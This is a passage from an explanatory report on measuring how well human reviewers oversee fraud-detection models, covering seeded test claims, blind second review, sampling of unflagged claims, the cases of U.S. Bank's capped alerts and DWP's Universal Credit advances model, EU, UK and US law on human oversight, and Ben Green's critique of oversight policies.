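A seeded test claim has a known correct answer, and the insurer places it in the queue to measure whether reviewers catch it. The insurer could build one from a confirmed fraud by changing the names, dates and account details. The test claim should pass through the same screens as any other claim, including the one for batch approval. The software must block the payment whatever the reviewer decides and keep the claim out of the model's training data.

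Suppose the insurer adds three fraudulent test claims a day for 20 working days, and its reviewers catch 45 of the 60, or 75%. With so few tests, the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 63% to 84%. Narrowing it to about five points either side would take nearly 300 tests.

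The average can also hide the most important failure. The table splits the same 60 tests by queue length and claim value, using invented counts.

| Queue | Claim value | Caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Small | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Normal | Large | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Long | Small | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Long | Large | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |

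An insurer with these results reviews claims well on quiet days but poorly on busy ones, especially the largest claims. Reviewers caught only 12 of the 20 large test claims, so the share of the money they protected is closer to 60% than to 75%. Ten tests are too few to measure the 30% catch rate precisely, but enough to justify more tests of large claims on busy days.

Some test claims should be honest, because otherwise a reviewer who refused every claim would get a perfect score. Honest claims also let the insurer separate the reviewers' ability from their decision criterion, using the formulas for d′ and c given earlier. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 fraudulent tests and refuse 6 of 60 honest ones, d′ is about 2.0 and c is about 0.3. If they later catch 36 and refuse 3, d′ is still about 1.9, but c has risen to about 0.7. Training them to spot forged receipts would then do little to help,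 because they can still tell fraudulent claims from honest ones about as well as before but now require more evidence before refusing a claim.

### What airports and laboratories have found

Airports have for years used the same idea, called threat image projection. The software adds an image of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real traveller's bag, and notifies the screener immediately when they have spotted a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require airports to use the system.

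The tests have been used primarily to train and monitor staff, and a legal requirement to use them is not evidence that they improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* therefore tested whether they do, by scattering test items with feedback through a laboratory search for rare targets. It reports a benefit, and also examines whether this extends to targets that don't resemble the test items. That matters for claims because if every test is a forged garage receipt, reviewers may get better at spotting those without getting better at spotting other kinds of fraud.

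In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) first tried several ways of correcting the criterion that people adopt when targets are rare, and these failed. They then concentrated the practice in short sessions instead of scattering it. Targets were common in these sessions, and people learned after each answer whether they had been right. People adopted a better criterion and kept it through longer periods with rare targets and no feedback. Caruso and colleagues think this happened because people based their expectations of how common targets were on the short sessions, the only ones with feedback.

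Giving each reviewer ten practice claims a day, half of them fraudulent, would use up all of the team's 300 spare minutes. A weekly session is more realistic. The experiments used searches that take seconds, so they don't show how long the improvement would last among people who spend six minutes on a claim. A looser criterion would also lead reviewers to stop more honest claimants.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting catch trials, another name for seeded tests, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Double screening costs far more than an occasional test, so tests could still be worth having. But a payer has better reason to use them to measure how well review works than to replace a second reviewer.

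Giving reviewers feedback on test claims would also show them when they have approved a fraud, which they otherwise rarely learn. In an experiment described in Caruso and colleagues' review, false feedback about misses made people more willing to report a target. A payer could get the same effect with accurate feedback.

### What the tests cost

Sixty tests at six minutes each take six hours a month, or $240 at $40 an hour. Adding 60 honest tests doubles both figures. The team has time for them on a normal day, because six tests take only 36 of the 300 spare minutes. On the flood day there is no spare time, and a manager will want to suspend the tests when they would be most informative. Even a few large test claims that day would be worth the 48 seconds each one takes.

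Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible scenarios. Reviewers can spot a fake claim if it has no earlier history or its policy number is from an odd range. If they recognise half of the tests and catch all of those, a measured catch rate of 75% means they catch only 50% of the rest. The insurer can afterwards give reviewers a list of claims and ask which ones they thought were tests, including some real, honest claims to see whether they are guessing.

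The effect of secret tests on trust is harder to estimate, but staff who discover them may reasonably feel that the insurer is trying to trap them. The insurer should therefore tell staff in advance that tests exist and what happens to the results. It should also be cautious about judging individual reviewers. If five reviewers share 60 tests equally, each gets 12, and a reviewer who catches 9 has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 91% for their catch rate. That range is too wide to show that this reviewer is worse than a colleague who caught 11.

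### Blind second review of approved claims

Test claims only contain frauds that somebody thought of. To find out what reviewers miss in real claims, the insurer can have a second person examine a random sample of approved ones. The second reviewer shouldn't know the first decision, so the sample should include some refused claims as well.

Suppose reviewers miss 16% of fraud, as under the middle criterion in the earlier table. They approve 224 claims on a normal day, four of them fraudulent. In a sample of 200 approved claims, a second reviewer of equal ability would refuse seven or eight, of which only about three would be fraudulent. The insurer therefore can't count a disagreement as the first reviewer's mistake until somebody has settled it with new evidence, for example by phoning the garage. The 200 reviews take 20 hours, so it makes sense to choose the claims with a probability that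 depends on their value, as in monetary-unit sampling.

The count will usually be too low because both people read the same documents and can believe the same forgery. Evidence on how much a second person adds is mixed. The finding described earlier was that searching in pairs doesn't help with rare targets, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers.

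### Random checks of claims that were never flagged

In the worked case, the model misses 25 frauds a day among the 9,750 claims it doesn't flag. Reviewers never see these, so neither their decisions nor a second review can reveal them.

Checking a random sample of unflagged claims can reveal missed fraud, though slowly. If the insurer checks 300, it should expect to find less than one fraud, and has a 46% chance of finding none. Even if it finds none, the fraud rate among unflagged claims could plausibly be as high as 1%, or nearly 100 frauds a day. Checking 300 claims over a month takes the team 90 minutes a day.

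Checking claims just below the threshold is much more productive than checking the wider sample. If the scores are accurate, 100 claims with scores between 0.04 and 0.05 should contain four or five frauds. Reviewers can use these claims to test whether the threshold is in the right place. The wider sample can catch kinds of fraud that the model doesn't recognise and scores near zero.

### Decision time and override rate

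The insurer's software already records each decision and how long it took. Approving a flagged claim overrides the flag, so the override rate is the share of flagged claims that reviewers approve. The insurer should compare decision times and override rates at different queue lengths, because monthly averages of either are not very informative.

The comparison has to involve similar claims, since the approval rate should rise if 2,000 legitimate small claims arrive. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of $1,200 claims with a score of 0.10 on quiet days and 98% of them on busy days. The share of these claims that are fraudulent probably hasn't fallen. If it is still a tenth, reviewers who refuse only 2% of the claims can catch at most a fifth of the fraudulent ones.

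Very short decisions are clear evidence of a problem, because nobody can read a claim in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged. Long decisions are much weaker evidence of careful review. A reviewer can leave a claim open during a phone call, and people who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked missed more defects even though they spent no less time. Records of decision times cost almost nothing to collect, so the insurer can use them as an early warning that it should add more test claims.

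### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank, a large American bank, measured what its monitoring for suspicious activity was missing, then stopped doing so. U.S. banks must monitor for possible money laundering and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until July 2014. It capped the six types of query that generated the most alerts.

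The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. It had only 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In internal notes, an employee wrote that the number of alerts the staff worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk. In a June 2013 review of wire transfers, the software had raised alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and the bank had examined fewer than 100.

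From 2007, the bank also had investigators examine a sample of alerts that fell just below the limits. In November 2011, its staff concluded that about half of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Such a report records a suspicion, not a proven crime, but a rate of 50% just below the limits suggests that the limits were badly wrong. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012.

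When the bank later re-examined part of the period, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of activity that suppressing the alerts had hidden. FinCEN imposed a penalty of $185 million, $70 million of it payable to the Treasury. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced a separate $75 million penalty. OCC (2018) lists ineffective independent testing among the failures the agency had found. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

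Limiting the queue to what reviewers can handle is not wrong in itself, and an insurer that ranks claims by expected loss also stops when time runs out. But U.S. Bank had a legal duty to look for suspicious activity, and an insurer generally has no such duty when deciding whether to check a $40 receipt. The bank also capped the number of alerts without regard to risk, and FinCEN found that it took steps to avoid telling its regulator about the caps. An insurer that sets a similar limit should keep checking some of the claims that fall below the cutoff and show the results to someone outside the claims department.

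### DWP's comparison groups

DWP has kept its random comparisons. NAO confirmed from DWP's documents that DWP also still hides the model's role from the employee who reviews a flagged advance, so the employee doesn't know what made the request look suspicious.

DWP's *UC Advances Model* (2025), the fairness assessment, explains how DWP calculated the figure of 2.9. DWP mixes random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests in equal parts. It then divides the share of all flagged requests that reviewers find fraudulent by the share they find fraudulent in this mixture. Calculated as described, the ratio could not exceed 2, even if the low-risk half contained no fraud. DWP presumably gives the low-risk requests more weight because there are more of them, but the assessment doesn't describe any weighting.

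The comparison provides some evidence about the reviewers as well as the model. If reviewers refused requests at random, both groups of requests would have the same refusal rate and the ratio would be 1. But the comparison can't show how much fraud reviewers miss. Suppose the true fraud rates were 29% among flagged requests and 10% in the control sample. Reviewers who missed half the fraud in both groups would record 14.5% and 5%, and the ratio would still be 2.9.

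The test for fairness has the same weakness. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. DWP concluded that the model was not working as effectively as expected and decided to retrain it. The model's performance is the most likely explanation, but reviewers being more lenient towards older people could also produce this pattern. Test requests that differed only in the claimant's age would show whether reviewers were more lenient.

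DWP also lacks a good estimate of the fraud that gets through. It samples payments of only five or six benefits each year, although the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) says that sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025-26. Advances have no sampling programme, so DWP infers from wider statistics that fraud in 2024-25 was between £0 and £60 million. The model's referrals saved at most £1.7 million a year. On those figures, the reviewers could have stopped anywhere from about 3% to almost all of the fraud that reached them and the model.

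*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP did not clarify whether the savings have covered the model's cost. DWP told Parliament that its wider controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud. It has since sent MPs a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness, with a letter dated 10 July 2026.

Another DWP programme shows how hard it is to compare fairly. In its targeted reviews of existing Universal Credit claims, staff found errors in 20% of cases in 2024-25. According to NAO, a random sample for the annual fraud statistics found errors in 24%, so targeting seemed to do worse than random selection. DWP replied that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the targeted reviews look for larger ones. Its equality analysis had concluded that targeting finds more error, by around 12 percentage points. A payer that wants a clear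 answer should have the same reviewers check the targeted and random cases and count errors in the same way.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

European law has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but most of them don't apply yet. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

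Many fraud models may not come under these duties. Annex III includes credit scoring but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. For insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover but doesn't mention claims, so an insurer's claims fraud model is probably outside the high-risk category. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them, with no exception for fraud. A European counterpart of DWP's model could well fall under that entry.

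Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An insurer whose reviewers refuse every claim above a certain fraud score could face the same argument. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds the phrase "meaningful human involvement" to the UK version of the rule.

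US state laws focus on health insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Both laws address the kind of mass denial that patients accuse Cigna of.

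All these rules mainly protect the claimant. An insurer that approves a fraudulent $48,000 claim in a batch has harmed itself and probably hasn't broken any of them. There is little in the law about how many frauds a reviewer should catch.

Insurance regulators are still working out what to ask insurers about AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the US state regulators, has been testing an AI Systems Evaluation Tool in 12 states. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) gives the projected pilot period as March to September 2026. The tool's four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs its AI systems, details of the high-risk ones, and the data behind them. States have used it in examinations of insurers' conduct and finances and in more general inquiries (NAIC, 2026). Each state chose whether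 to participate because the NAIC has no authority to impose a pilot, according to a commissioner cited in NAIC (2025).

The pilot focuses mainly on harm to consumers, such as inaccuracy and discrimination, according to Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*. It also covers risks to the insurer's finances, under which a regulator could reasonably ask about missed fraud. An article by the software vendor Monitaur, *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026), says a working group planned to refine the tool in September and October.

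### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He found that they expect people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people are generally unable to do this. The policies then make a faulty system look safe and let the agency and the developer pass the blame to the employee who signed the decision.

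DWP's fairness assessment contains the kind of argument he criticises. After finding that the model refers too many older claimants, DWP justified keeping it partly by saying that a human always makes the decision. Honest claimants still had to find extra evidence. In August 2026, the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model without further action. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) says the IMA was satisfied with DWP's safeguards, but some of the information the IMA relied on is classified, so the public can't check that conclusion.

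Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both.

Others accept much of his evidence but would keep the human reviewer and change the system around them. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, much as democracies limit the power of officials they don't fully trust. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people do more than correct errors, such as treating those affected with dignity and giving them someone to hold accountable. A reviewer who listens to a claimant before refusing a benefit may be worth having even if the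 refusals become no more accurate.

That defence works better for refusals than for payments, because a fraudster whose claim is paid doesn't need a hearing. Green's demand for evidence is fair when a reviewer's job is to stop fraud, and seeded test claims are a practical way to meet it. If reviewers fail the tests, though, the payer still needs some way to decide the $48,000 claim. Paying it automatically would lose $2,400 on average, and automatically refusing every claim like it would turn away 19 honest people for each fraudster.
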